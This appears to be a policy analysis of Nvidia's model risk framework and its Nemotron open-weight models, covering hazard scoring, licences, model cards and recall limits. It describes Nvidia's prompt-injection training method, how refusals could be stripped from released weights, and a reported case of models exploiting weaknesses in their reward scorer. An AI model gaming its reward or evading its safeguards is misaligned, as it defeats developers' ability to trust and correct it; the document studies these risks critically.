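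Some discount for rarity is justified, and Nvidia's discount for probability alone is quite small. If "very low" meant one chance in a million and "high" meant one in two, the likely event would be 500,000 times more probable, but its frequency score would be only four times higher. The problem is that the worst severity score is also only four times the mildest, although real harms range from a moment's annoyance to mass death. The formula also leaves out the number of victims.

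This weakens Nvidia's argument for relative scores. Even if the exact numbers don't matter, the ranking has to be right, and it isn't when the formula gives a possible mass killing the same score as a pricing error.

### Choosing controls

In the fourth step, the team chooses controls and estimates their effect on each term of the formula. Nvidia does not prescribe a control for each hazard. Simkin and colleagues call doing so "infeasible" given the number and variety of the company's models, so engineers choose the controls relevant to their product.

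This approach is useful because it makes a team say how a control is supposed to help. For example, a cap on requests slows down someone trying to produce a million disinformation articles, but it doesn't make the model less likely to write disinformation when asked. Writing "reduces speed of onset" beside the cap makes that limited claim explicit.

Nvidia sorts some controls in ways that could lead a team to the wrong score. It lists identity checks on heavy users under speed of onset, although they more obviously make misuse rarer. It also counts licence prohibitions as making hazards more predictable, but they do so only if users obey them.

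Nvidia lists its evaluation software under "hazard detection" because it can reveal vulnerabilities and unexpected failures. Finding a weakness in the laboratory helps developers, but it does not make the resulting harm easier to notice once the product is in use. If a team lowered its detectability score simply because it had tested the model, the score would reflect what the team knows rather than how detectable the hazard is.

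Nvidia also plans to restrict how freely users of NeMo Customizer, its fine-tuning software, can train a frontier model on dangerous material or reduce how often it refuses requests. The restriction would not affect someone who had already downloaded the weights and used different software.

### The disinformation example

Nvidia illustrates the process with a template for a model that could spread disinformation. The source of the hazard is an adversarial prompt, meaning an instruction that someone writes to make the model misbehave. The initial score is 49. The template then lists three controls:

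- A filter blocks toxic prompts, which reduces the likelihood.
- A limit on the rate of requests reduces the speed of onset.
- An implicit watermark, a hidden statistical or cryptographic marker in the model's output, increases detectability.

With these controls in place, the residual risk is 5. The template gives neither the component scores nor any calculation.

Nvidia's framework scores only one hazard, and it gives that hazard a 49, which its own formula cannot produce. The only possible scores above 36 are 40, 48 and 64. The 49 may be just a placeholder, since Simkin and colleagues present the table as a template.

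Starting from 48 instead, one can work out what the controls would have to achieve. If each control changes only the term listed beside it, duration and predictability stay the same. There are then exactly two ways to get from 48 to 5:

| | Frequency | Duration + onset | Detectability + predictability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Permanent hazard, before** | 4 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 1 | 48 |
| **Permanent hazard, after** | 1 | 2 + 0.5 | 1 + 1 | 5 |
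| **Intermittent hazard, before** | 4 | 1 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 48 |
| **Intermittent hazard, after** | 1 | 1 + 1 | 0.5 + 2 | 5 |

Both require frequency to fall from 4 (high probability) to 1 (very low). A hazard of medium frequency with the worst values for everything else also scores 48, but the three controls could not bring its score below 6.25.

The result therefore depends heavily on the prompt filter. If the filter had no effect and the other two controls worked as assumed in the table above, the residual risk would be 20 in either case. If the filter reduced the probability only to "low", the residual risk would be 10.

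A filter for toxic prompts probably could not do so much, because a request for disinformation need not contain anything toxic. Someone can politely ask for a news report about an event that never happened, and the filter would have to detect the purpose of the request from inoffensive wording.

People can't see or hear an implicit watermark, so it helps a platform that scans for one but not a reader who comes across a false article. Nvidia encourages companies that build on its models to add visible labels, but does not integrate them into the models.

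The calculation also assumes that all three controls are present. Someone who downloads the model to spread disinformation has no reason to add any of them, and without them the score would still be 48. Nvidia could record two residual scores for a downloadable model, one with the recommended controls and one without, but the template has room for only one.

### Residual risk without a limit

In the final step, risk evaluation, the team compares the residual risk with the initial risk. It can use results from red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and from public benchmarks, some of which test for bias, falsehoods or hazardous knowledge.

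Nvidia has a process for adjusting the amount of testing to the confidence it needs. During development, when models change often, a team might test at 50 percent confidence to see general trends. For results that will appear in the model card, it might test at 95 to 99 percent. The hazard score doesn't include a confidence level. A team unsure whether a hazard's frequency is 1 or 2 still records one number, and choosing 2 over 1 doubles the score.

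Simkin and colleagues also write that a team should be able to categorise a product's "cumulative risk", but they give no method for combining hazards. For example, the framework doesn't establish whether a product with one hazard scored at 20 is riskier than a product with ten hazards scored at 10 each.

The framework also doesn't give a score at which Nvidia would refuse to release a product. The template ends with a score of 5 but doesn't indicate whether 5 is acceptable, or whether 10 or 20 would have been. Nvidia mentions pausing development "when necessary" and withdrawing a model as a last resort, but it doesn't tie either action to a score. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, call for thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable.

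Nvidia could easily announce a maximum residual score, but the formula makes a good one hard to choose. A hazard with very low probability never scores above 16, so a maximum of 16 or more would permit any catastrophe that a team considered very unlikely, however many people it might kill. A maximum just below 16 would block the worst of these catastrophes, but also the chatbot that often quotes wrong prices and 99 of the other 322 possible combinations. To block those catastrophes without blocking the chatbot, Nvidia would have to account for the number of victims in its severity score or set a different rule for catastrophic hazards.

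## The Nemotron models and the terms of their release

Nvidia published its framework before it released any of the current Nemotron models. In early 2025 the name mostly referred to versions of Meta's Llama models that Nvidia had trained further. The current generation, which Nvidia trained from scratch, began with Nemotron 3 Nano on 15 December 2025. The version numbers do not follow the order of release. Nemotron-4 340B came out in June 2024 and is not part of the Nemotron 4 family that Nvidia plans for 2027.

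### The family in December 2026

Most of the larger models are mixtures of experts. A learned router sends each piece of text to a few of many specialised sub-networks, so only a fraction of the parameters is active at any step. Ultra, for example, uses about a tenth of its parameters at a time. The memory a model needs depends largely on its total number of parameters, and the computation depends largely on how many are active.

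The table combines Nvidia's August 2026 summary of the family with its October launch post *Open From Data Center to Desktop* and Dotson's (2026) report on that launch, *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems*. Parameter counts are in billions, as rounded by Nvidia.

| Model | Released | Total | Active | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nemotron 3 Nano** | 15 December 2025 | 30 | 3 | Narrow jobs inside a larger agent, such as debugging or summarising |
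| **Nemotron 3 Super** | March 2026 | 120 | 12 | Reasoning and tool use in groups of agents |
| **Nemotron 3 Nano Omni** | April 2026 | 30 | 3 | Interpreting video, audio, images and documents; operating a computer |
| **Nemotron 3 Ultra** | 4 June 2026 | 550 | 55 | The hardest reasoning, long-term planning, directing other agents |
| **Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety** | June 2026 | 4 | 4 | Guard model for text and images |
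| **Nemotron 3.5 Lightning** | 11 August 2026 | 30 | 3 | Fast routine steps for agents that run continuously |
| **Nemotron 3.5 Super VL** | 15 October 2026 | 120 | not stated | High-volume business tasks with text and images |
| **Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B** | 15 October 2026 | 74 | 9 | Everyday agent tasks on a personal computer |

The family also includes models for speech recognition, document parsing and search, and a smaller Bolt for voice assistants, which Nvidia scheduled for 23 October.

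The models' hardware requirements vary widely. Ultra needs at least eight of Nvidia's recent data center processors, according to Nvidia's model card, while Lightning can run on one. Bolt 74B stores its parameters at two-bit precision, so it fits in 24 gigabytes of memory and can run on a gaming PC. People who run it that way don't need to rent a server, so no cloud company is in a position to notice misuse.

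On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced that it would release Nemotron 4 Super, the first model in its family, in early 2027. The company expects a new architecture to make the model generate text five times faster, with "frontier accuracy" in coding and office work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that Ultra and Lightning versions will follow (*英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型*, 2026). The report also describes Nemotron 3.5 Decision, an 8-billion-parameter model due in mid-December that makes quick choices for other agents, such as which tool to use or whether to send a request to a larger model or a person.

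### Capability compared with other models

An independent comparison from March 2026 put Nemotron well behind the leading closed models and slightly ahead of an open-weight rival of similar size. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines results from several benchmarks into a single intelligence index. TechBriefly (2026) reported these scores:

| Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Closed | 57 |
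| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Closed | 57 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Open | 36 |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | Open | 33 |

Super's clearest advantage was speed. It produced 478 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, compared with 264 for gpt-oss-120B, the next fastest in its class. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called Super the first American leader in open weights since Meta's Llama 4. However, Super led OpenAI's open model by only three points.

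These scores don't show how large the gap is now, because they predate both Ultra and Super VL, and the closed models in the table have also had successors. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, Nvidia measured 65 to 70.4 percent for Ultra, depending on the software around the model, and about 52 percent for Lightning. Ultra is therefore considerably better at programming than Lightning, but these figures don't compare either model with the leading closed models.

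Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index are also easy to confuse. Nvidia quotes a score of 52 for Nano on version 3.0, far above Super's 36, even though Nano is the smaller model. The index had probably become harder by the time Artificial Analysis tested Super.

When Nvidia markets a model as the most accurate or fastest "in its class", it is comparing the model with others of about the same size. It says Super VL is comparable with its largest reasoning model on tasks such as following instructions, using tools and interpreting images, at roughly a fifth of the size. That is a claim about efficiency, and Nvidia acknowledges in its summary that the case for Nemotron is "economic rather than a claim to top a leaderboard".

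Super was therefore far from being a frontier model in March under either Nvidia's definition or the Seoul one, though its risk level does not depend on its rank.

### What Nvidia releases and what it keeps

An open-weight release requires only the weights, but Nvidia also publishes training data, the recipes it used for training and evaluation, and 55 reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that reward a model for good work. About 50 of the post-training datasets carry a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse them with attribution.

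This openness helps safety research because outsiders can search the data for the source of a model's behavior and repeat Nvidia's tests. It also helps people who want a model without safety training. The technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) announces the release of Nano in two versions, one from before post-training and one from after. Someone could start from the earlier version, which would have few refusals to remove, and use the published recipes and data to teach it to follow instructions without the safety examples.

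Nvidia has not released all of Lightning's training data. In the model card, Nvidia (2026) writes that it is releasing the final pre-training and post-training data, but the card also lists fifteen private datasets. Six of these, including a collection of coding problems from HackerRank, belong to other companies. The other nine are Nvidia's own and include data for long documents and software engineering. Outsiders can therefore reproduce much, but not all, of the training.

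Users have to apply for access to the main collections of pre-training data, may use them only to train their own AI systems, and may not pass them on. Nvidia can end the agreement on 30 days' notice, after which a user has 14 days to delete every copy and must certify the deletion. This gives Nvidia a legal means of recalling the data, which it lacks for the finished models under its newest licence.

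For the same reason, "open source" is a misleading label. Nvidia's product page calls Nemotron "truly open source", but its own summary says that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, has approved neither of the two main Nemotron licences. The summary recommends "open weights" or "open model" instead.

### Why Nvidia gives the models away

Nvidia's main public argument is about cost and control. An agent working for hours may call a model thousands of times, mostly for routine steps. A company can save money by using a small, fast model for those steps and an expensive one only for planning. A company that has the small model's weights can also train it on its own data without sending that data to anyone. Nvidia adds that organisations can run open models wherever regulation, national sovereignty or rules on data location require.

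Nvidia's executives also make a political case for open weights. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang argues that open weights spread AI leadership across companies, institutions and communities, and that this is how AI can "advance safely". According to 凤凰网, Kari Briski, the vice president responsible for open models, presents them as essential to American leadership. These aims are in tension, because a model that anyone can download also strengthens American companies' foreign competitors.

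Nvidia has a clear commercial motive for releasing the models. In its October launch post, it promises a suitable model to any organisation "that wants to run agents on NVIDIA infrastructure". The weights are free, but customers need Nvidia's enterprise software to run its packaged versions, and that software has a list price of $4,500 per processor per year. The weights may also run on other companies' processors, but Nvidia designs and tunes the models for its own.

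An outside account, Martindale's (2026) *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*, supports this reading. It connects the December announcements with the market for Nvidia's processors. The price of renting them in Asian data centers had fallen after the United States closed routes for smuggling them to China. Martindale thinks Nvidia now wants everyone to run models locally, which would suit a hardware company. The fall in prices can't be the original reason for Nemotron, which is several years older.

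In September 2026 Nvidia also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion. The site has more than 3 million models and 18 million users. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue. Huang promises that the site will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia processors to use it.

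Nvidia shares some of the work of building the models with the Nemotron Coalition. The coalition's eight founding members include the model developers Mistral AI, Reflection AI and Sarvam, and companies such as Cursor and LangChain that make tools for programmers. Nvidia contributed computing power for a base model that it developed with Mistral, and Nemotron 4 is to be built on that model. By December the partners also included the security companies CrowdStrike, ReversingLabs and Veracode. The commitments are loose. Nvidia writes that members "may contribute" their expertise, and labels each company's part as "expected".

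Nvidia counted more than 50 million downloads of Nemotron models in the year to April 2026. Over 30 days that summer, its servers handled about 137 million calls to Super, Ultra, Nano and Nano Omni combined. Downloaded copies probably account for far more use than Nvidia can see, since each copy can answer any number of requests.

Nvidia advertises this lack of oversight to customers. The October post recommends Super VL as a model that organisations can adapt, "rather than one subject to a provider's restrictions". That freedom benefits a bank with confidential records, but it also benefits anyone a closed model's provider would have blocked.

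### From guardrail clauses to a permissive licence

The current models come with several different licences, and Nvidia has generally moved toward fewer conditions. It introduced the NVIDIA Open Model License with Nemotron-4 340B in 2024. A version from April 2025 automatically ended a user's rights if they bypassed, disabled or weakened a safety guardrail "contained in the Model".

Nvidia later softened the clause to let users remove a guardrail if they replaced it with "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". For instance, a hospital could swap a general filter for one that allowed frank questions about drug doses. Someone who removed the filter without replacing it would still lose the right to use the model.

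The words "contained in the Model" leave the clause's scope uncertain. NeMo Guardrails is separate software, so a user who downloads only the weights has arguably not disabled anything in the model. Refusals learned in post-training are part of the weights, so retraining the model to remove them looks much more like a breach. But the clause does not mention refusals, and a user could argue that a learned behavior is not a guardrail.

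The newer licences are as follows:

| Licence | Models | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| **NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License** | Nano, Super | Allows commercial use; Nvidia intends it to be permissive |
| **NVIDIA Open Model Agreement** | Nano Omni | Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence and keep copyright notices |
| **OpenMDW-1.1** | Ultra, Lightning | Allows commercial use; no restrictions on outputs |
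| **OpenMDW-1.1 and Google's Gemma terms** | Content Safety | Adds Google's policy on prohibited uses |

Nano and Super seem to have changed licence after their release. Hugging Face's *Nemotron 3 Nano* lists Nano under the older Open Model License, and VentureBeat reported that Super launched under the same licence, including its "safeguard" clauses. Nvidia's model card for Super now lists the Nemotron Open Model License. The change is possible because both models' files link to the licence terms instead of including them. Nvidia warns in its summary that the linked text can change without any visible change to a model's files.

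The Nemotron licence is looser than its predecessor. AboutCode, which maintains a database of software licences, classes Nvidia's Open Model License (2025) as "Proprietary Free" and Nvidia's Nemotron licence (2025) as "Permissive". An AI-written comparison posted by the forum user JockY lists the freedom to modify guardrails as one difference. This is weak evidence by itself, but it fits AboutCode's classification.

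OpenMDW-1.1 comes from the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. Nvidia describes it as a permissive licence. Such licences typically require users to preserve notices and otherwise let them do what they like. If that description is accurate, OpenMDW-1.1 contains no list of forbidden uses, and a user who trains a model to stop refusing requests keeps the right to use the modified version. Laws against fraud or weapons development apply regardless of the licence.

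Content Safety is an exception because Nvidia built it from Google's Gemma 3, so Google's terms also apply to it. Google's policy on prohibited uses therefore covers a small model that checks other models for harmful content, while the licence for Ultra, which is over a hundred times larger and can plan and act, has no comparable policy.

### What the change does to Nvidia's controls

Under Nvidia's framework, a licence prohibition can lower a hazard's score for predictability. If a team rated a hazard 1 for detectability and gave it the worst values for everything else, its overall score would be 4 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 48. If the team then decided that a licence prohibition changed predictability from "random" to "uniform", the overall score would fall to 4 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 1) = 32. A permissive licence contains no such prohibition, so for Ultra and Lightning the score should stay at 48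 unless another control lowers it.

The loss matters little for the worst misuse. Someone planning a chemical attack will not stop because a licence forbids it, and Nvidia would probably never learn who downloaded the file. Even under the older licence, a reduction from 48 to 32 would have been hard to justify for chemical attacks.

It matters more for people and companies that operate openly. Under the older terms, if a company sold a version of Nemotron with its refusals removed, Nvidia could have argued that the company had lost its rights, and could have asked websites to remove that version. A large customer's lawyers would also have noticed the clause and might have insisted on a replacement guardrail. With OpenMDW-1.1, Nvidia gives up that argument and has to rely on persuasion or the law.

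There are good reasons to drop the clause. It could deter researchers who disable safeguards to study how easily they fail, and security companies that need a model to discuss malicious code. Automatic termination is also a harsh penalty for breaking a rule with unclear limits. But Nvidia could have kept a narrower rule, such as a ban on a few severe uses with an exemption for research.

The timing is harder to defend on safety grounds. Nvidia switched to OpenMDW-1.1 with Ultra, the largest and most capable Nemotron 3 model, and left Nano and Super on its own, stricter licence. If licence terms reduce risk at all, keeping the stricter terms for the stronger model would better fit a framework that calls for more care at higher levels of risk.

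Nvidia still sets separate terms for people who use the models on its servers, where it can also enforce them. The purchase of Hugging Face could also let Nvidia decide which modified models the site hosts, and so exclude some even if their licences allow them to be shared. Doing so could conflict with Huang's promise of openness.

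## Which risk level Nemotron and other Nvidia models would receive

Nvidia's model cards for Ultra and Lightning give no risk level. The levels below come from applying the framework's published rules to each model's public description. They are not Nvidia's own ratings, and Nvidia staff may know facts that would change them.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra in the three rows

Ultra is the largest current Nemotron model. In its model card, Nvidia (2026) describes it as a "general purpose reasoning and chat model" for developers who build agents, chatbots and other applications.

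The card lists chat, instruction following, chatbot development, code generation, reasoning and customer service as Ultra's applications. Most of these are tasks, not industries, so Ultra most naturally scores 1 for use, as a model with no intended industry. But Nvidia also recommends Ultra for IT security on its product page, and the table gives "defense and security" a 4. Although that entry may refer to armies and police, an agent that defends a company's network is a security product, so a cautious team would score Ultra 4.

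A team could defend three capability scores for Ultra. Ultra takes in text and produces text, so it scores 2 as a text generator. It also writes software, uses tools, searches the web and solves olympiad mathematics problems, so it scores 4 if these count as a wide variety of distinct capabilities. If its users decide what it is for, its capabilities are undefined and it scores 5.

For autonomy, Ultra scores 1 when people send it requests through Nvidia's website. It scores 3 or more when a developer connects it to a harness, which is software that carries out the model's commands and sends back the results. The exact score depends on how much a person oversees the model.

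| Reading of Ultra | Use | Capability | Autonomy | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generator behind an inference API | 1 | 2 | 1 | MR2 |
| Text generator in a non-deterministic agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | MR3 |
| Text generator for IT security | 4 | 2 | 1 | MR4 |
| Model with many distinct capabilities | 1 | 4 | 1 | MR4 |
| Model with undefined capabilities | 1 | 5 | 1 | MR5 |
| Text generator in an agent that acts without approval | 1 | 2 | 5 | MR5 |

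Every level except MR1 is possible. The choice has practical consequences, because the detailed assessment is mandatory only at MR4 and MR5.

MR2 is the hardest risk level to defend. Every language model generates text, so if generating text determined the capability score, even the most capable one in the world could not score 5.

MR5 fits Ultra best, since Nvidia calls the model general-purpose and lets developers decide how to use it. Simkin and colleagues base the MR5 threshold on undefined capabilities "or high levels of autonomy", and a model can have either without leading the field. This weakens the main argument for MR4, which is that they attach the words "frontier models" to MR5 and Ultra does not surpass every other model.

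Ultra's training also makes an autonomy score of 1 look too low. According to Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company trained the model on about 370,000 recorded sessions in which an AI agent worked at a command line. Nvidia also trained Ultra to act more like a specialized version that took up to 200 turns to repair a piece of software. In its summary of the family, Nvidia lists long-running agent behavior as a training objective, so that developers don't have to produce it through prompts. What the model has learned about acting is in the weights, so anyone who downloads them only has to supply a harness for the model to act. Nvidia trained Ultra with several harnesses that anyone can download, such as OpenHands and OpenCode.

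Lightning would also be at MR5 on this reading. Nvidia calls it general-purpose too and recommends it for "long-running autonomous agents". But it is much weaker than Ultra, scoring 24.6 to Ultra's 56.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at the command line. The two models would get the same level because the levels in the table don't depend on how well a model performs.

Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, the small guard model, may by contrast be rated too low. It sorts text and images into safe and unsafe, a task the table does not list, and the nearest entries, such as object detection, score 1. Because it also has no intended industry and no autonomy, it could end up at MR1, even though its mistakes would let harmful material through in every product that relies on it.

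### What the model cards contain

Simkin and colleagues write that Nvidia stores "all relevant data from the risk evaluation process" in its model cards. The cards for Ultra and Lightning contain a lot about training data and about performance in coding, reasoning and office work. But their sections on safety, bias and explainability give no risk level, hazard score or residual risk, and their benchmark tables include no test of dangerous capabilities.

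The most useful safety entry in both cards is a warning that Nvidia's heavy training of the models to follow instructions makes them more susceptible to jailbreaking (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as a web page). In an agent without effective guardrails, this could allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer. Nvidia repeats the warning on a documentation page for Lightning.

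That frank description already names a cause, a harm and a control, and lacks only the numbers. Suppose a team rated the frequency of successful attacks medium (3), their duration intermittent (1) and their onset instantaneous (2), and gave detectability and predictability their middle value of 1 each. The hazard would score 3 × (1 + 2) × (1 + 1) = 18. If a guardrail reduced the frequency to very low (1), the residual risk would be 6. If the card listed both scores, a customer tempted to skip the guardrail could see how much it lowers the estimated risk.

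Other entries are less helpful:

- For content safety, the cards name two datasets that Nvidia used in its evaluation but give no results.
- For bias, they name a benchmark called BBQ, also without a score, and limit the testing to English. Ultra supports nine other languages.
- Under "life critical impact", both cards have "Not Applicable", although Ultra's card recommends the model for "high-stakes analytical workloads".
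- Both state that the model meets Nvidia's quality standards, without explaining what the standards require.

Nvidia gives almost identical safety answers on the two cards and repeats them on Lightning's separate safety page. Both cards describe the intended users as people working with "image content", although neither model accepts or produces images. This suggests that Nvidia filled in a template for the whole family. Lightning's list of risks mainly adds that the model may talk as if it had preferences and emotions.

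Nvidia reports one problem with Lightning's training data that is relevant to persuasion, one of the framework's four frontier hazards. Some of the models that generated training examples occasionally favored particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. Nvidia removed the examples that matched certain keywords and patterns. Such a filter catches obvious phrases more easily than a subtle slant, so it would make sense for the card to include a test of Lightning's own political answers.

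The lack of dangerous-capability results is more serious because the framework names a suitable test. Simkin and colleagues list WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge, among the tools for finding early warning signs. They also write that Nvidia treats Garak, its scanner for weaknesses in language models, as a "highest-priority assessment" before release. Neither test is among the benchmarks in the two cards. The cards do include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Ultra answers 87 percent of them correctly. That score is a good reason to run WMDP and publish the result, though it doesn't show that Ultra could help anyone make a weapon.

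### What the technical reports add

The technical reports describe how Nvidia trained the models to behave safely. For Super, the company first sorted risky requests into classes, each with its own kind of response, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). It then generated example answers that included reasoning about why a request might be unsafe, and used a classifier to remove any unsafe answers.

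Nvidia reused about 45,000 of these examples for Ultra and translated them into six languages. To check the translations, Nvidia translated them back into English and discarded the 10 to 15 percent whose meaning had changed too much. The final set had about 135,000 examples. None were in Hindi, Korean or Brazilian Portuguese, which Ultra also supports. Refusals learned in one language often carry over to others, but the report contains no score showing how well they do so for Ultra.

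Nvidia also trained Ultra to resist prompt injection. In each exercise, a user makes a harmless request that requires the model to read a document, such as a support ticket. The document contains a hidden instruction to do something else, such as changing a record or sending data to an outsider. The model passes if it does not follow that instruction.

To find effective attacks, Nvidia had Super rewrite the hidden instructions until Nano followed them, and kept only the successful versions. The method takes little compute and the pass criterion is clear. But Nano has about an eighteenth of Ultra's parameters, and an attack that works on Nano might have failed on Ultra even without the training. The report gives no pass rate for Ultra, so it is hard to tell how much the training helped.

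Nvidia compares Ultra with six other open models on 35 scores, none of which measures refusals, resistance to attack or hazardous knowledge. The closest is a test of how often a model avoids inventing an answer. For the October release, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a test suite for Super that covers agents, reasoning, images and other media, conversation, long texts and languages, but it does not list safety.

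Ultra's technical report does contain a finding about loss of control, the risk that the framework leaves out of its frontier hazards. During part of the training, a second model scores the answers, and the model in training learns to produce answers that score well. Nvidia observed that larger and more capable models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the scoring model. Scoring models that reason before they judge reduce the problem, but Nvidia still found substantial failures. It responded by building a larger scoring model from Ultra. In the software exercises, the company also deleted the project's later history and blocked downloads so that the agent could not copy the correct repair.

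These are small-scale examples of a model getting its reward without doing what its developers wanted. They don't show that Ultra would resist correction, but a team scoring a loss-of-control hazard would want this kind of evidence. They are missing from the "known risks" in Ultra's card.

*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) lists three of the framework's four authors, Simkin, Derczynski and Parisien, as members of that model's safety team, so a lack of contact between the framework's authors and the model builders probably doesn't explain the missing ratings.

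Nvidia may have rated Ultra and Lightning at MR2 or MR3, where the framework does not require hazard scores. It may have scored the hazards and kept the results private, or it may not have applied the framework to these models at all. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened. If Nvidia added the risk level to each model's card, outsiders could at least see whether the framework required a detailed assessment.

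Customers may soon find it easier to assess models themselves. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced Model Risk Bench, which draws on contributions from Microsoft and other companies and is meant to help businesses assess and address model risk. It could help a bank decide whether Ultra suits its purposes. But the bank would decide this after Ultra's release, so its assessment could not replace the one that Nvidia's framework calls for before release.

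### Four ways to deliver a model

The controls Nvidia can apply depend on how it delivers a model. Simkin and colleagues distinguish four types of product: model files, containers, web-based inference APIs and complete systems such as robots. A customer who takes a file or a container has to build the rest of the product. Nvidia offers the APIs mainly so that developers can try a model before doing that work.

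For a file or container without a specific use, the framework applies controls only to the model and its data. For Ultra, these include safety training and a guard model that Nvidia used to remove harmful material from the training data. Filtering the data has an advantage over refusals because training a model to be more obedient doesn't give it knowledge it never learned. A user would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

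Containers add less safety over files than they appear to. They isolate the model from the rest of the computer, which mainly prevents software conflicts and outside interference. The customer can still ask the model for help with a crime, and controls the machine on which the container runs.

When Nvidia provides a model through an inference API, it can also monitor and restrict requests. A complete system gives its maker the most options. For example, a robot's maker can limit the robot's speed or add an emergency stop, neither of which depends on what the model has learned.

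Ultra shows why assessing each product type separately is not enough. Nvidia released it both on its own website and on Hugging Face on 4 June 2026, so someone whom Nvidia blocks on its website can download the same model from Hugging Face. The website's controls still protect people who use Ultra there, but do little to reduce the danger from a determined attacker. For deliberate misuse, a fair residual score for the whole release would be the score for the downloadable version.

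### Why Nvidia cannot recall released weights

The framework includes several remedies for problems that appear after a release. Most work well for models running on Nvidia's servers, but poorly or not at all for weights that someone has already copied.

| Remedy | On Nvidia's servers | On copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | Takes effect for every user | Takes effect only for users who choose to switch |
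| Withdrawal or deletion | Ends all access | Stops some new downloads; existing copies still work |
| Caps on requests | Slow down large-scale misuse | No effect |
| Identity checks on heavy users | Can stop a suspicious customer | No effect |
| Blocking of unsafe requests | Works as well as the filter does | Works only if the user installs a filter |
| Warnings to other developers | Help them to respond | Help those who want to respond |

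This difference should change the hazard score. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and the team rates its frequency medium (3), its onset rapid (1), and both detectability and predictability at 1. If Nvidia can switch every user to an earlier version within hours, the team could call the hazard transient (0.5), and the score would be 3 × (0.5 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 9. If copies with the flaw will circulate indefinitely, the hazard is permanent (2), and the score is 3 × (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 18. The safety drills Nvidia recommends may help staff respond faster, but staff can't roll back copies on other people's computers.

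Many users would cooperate with Nvidia's remedies. If Nvidia made Ultra more resistant to prompt injection, a bank that runs its own copy would want the new version, just as it wants security updates for other software. The remedies are therefore reasonably good for flaws that harm the user. They fail when the user causes the harm, because a fraudster who relies on a flaw has a strong incentive to keep the old version.

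In its summary, Nvidia recommends Nemotron even for "air-gapped environments", meaning computers with no connection to outside networks. Nvidia can't see or change a model running on these computers.

Hardware requirements limit misuse of the largest model, Ultra, to some extent. Its compressed version needs at least four of Nvidia's B200 processors or eight of the older H100s, according to Nvidia. Few individuals own such machines, and a cloud company could refuse to rent them to a known criminal. But a well-funded group could buy them. Nvidia lists even the uncompressed version as compatible with two types of Dell server, which an organisation can install in its own building. These requirements also don't apply to the smaller Nemotron models that run on a single processor.

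Simkin and colleagues suggest giving a limited audience access first and widening it as the company learns more about the risks. This remedy suits open weights best, but Nvidia can use it only before it publishes them. It could have offered Ultra only through its website for a few months, watched how people misused it, and then decided whether to publish the weights. Instead, it released both versions on the same day. A delay would have lost Nvidia some goodwill among developers and might not have revealed misuse that requires retraining the model, but the company can't change its mind once the weights are published.

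### Video, biology, robots and vehicles

Nvidia also publishes models for more specialised work. Cosmos generates video. CodonFM 5B, which Nvidia offers through its BioNeMo platform, is a biology model for designing treatments. GR00T 2 controls robots, and Alpamayo 2 Edge drives vehicles and other machines in farming, construction, mining and logistics. The table shows the risk levels these models would probably receive under the published rules.

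| Model | Use | Capability | Autonomy | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cosmos** | 1, or 3 for robotics | 2, as image synthesis | 1 | MR2 or MR3 |
| **CodonFM 5B** | 3, healthcare | 3, molecule discovery | 1 | MR3 |
| **GR00T 2** | 3, robotics | Up to 4, for many distinct tasks | 1 as a file; 3 to 5 in a robot | MR3 to MR5 |
| **Alpamayo 2 Edge** | 3, transportation or robotics | No close match | 1 as a file; 3 to 5 in a vehicle | MR3 to MR5 |

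Cosmos has the most clearly documented safeguards of the four. Before Cosmos generates a video, a guard model and a list of forbidden words check the user's request, and another program rewrites it. Simkin and colleagues explain that afterwards, a classifier blocks harmful footage and a filter blurs faces. These safeguards suit the main dangers of a video generator, such as violent footage or fake recordings of real people. But they are separate programs, so they protect only products that include them.

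Nvidia introduced the latest versions of the other three in its December announcement. The summary describes what they can do and mentions no safeguards, but one wouldn't expect a press release to cover safeguards.

CodonFM's likely level shows a gap in the framework. Biological weapons are among Nvidia's four frontier hazards, yet a model for designing biological molecules would normally be at MR3, one level below where a detailed assessment becomes mandatory. There is no evidence here that CodonFM could help anyone make a weapon, and it may well be harmless, but the rules would not require its developers to score that hazard. By contrast, the shop-entry monitor that acts without approval is at MR5 and has to go through the whole process. Nvidia could close the gap by requiring a detailed assessment for any model whose purpose relates to one of the four frontier hazards.

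The robot and vehicle models are at the other extreme. A car's perception module stays at MR3, but a truck that Alpamayo steers through a mine without a person's approval would be at MR5. The framework's exception for restricted use is practical here, because the truck's maker could lower the level to MR4 by testing the truck in one mine and physically preventing it from leaving. Someone who downloaded the model and put it in a different machine would have to repeat that work, but Nvidia could not make them do it.

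### Nvidia's claims to be at the frontier

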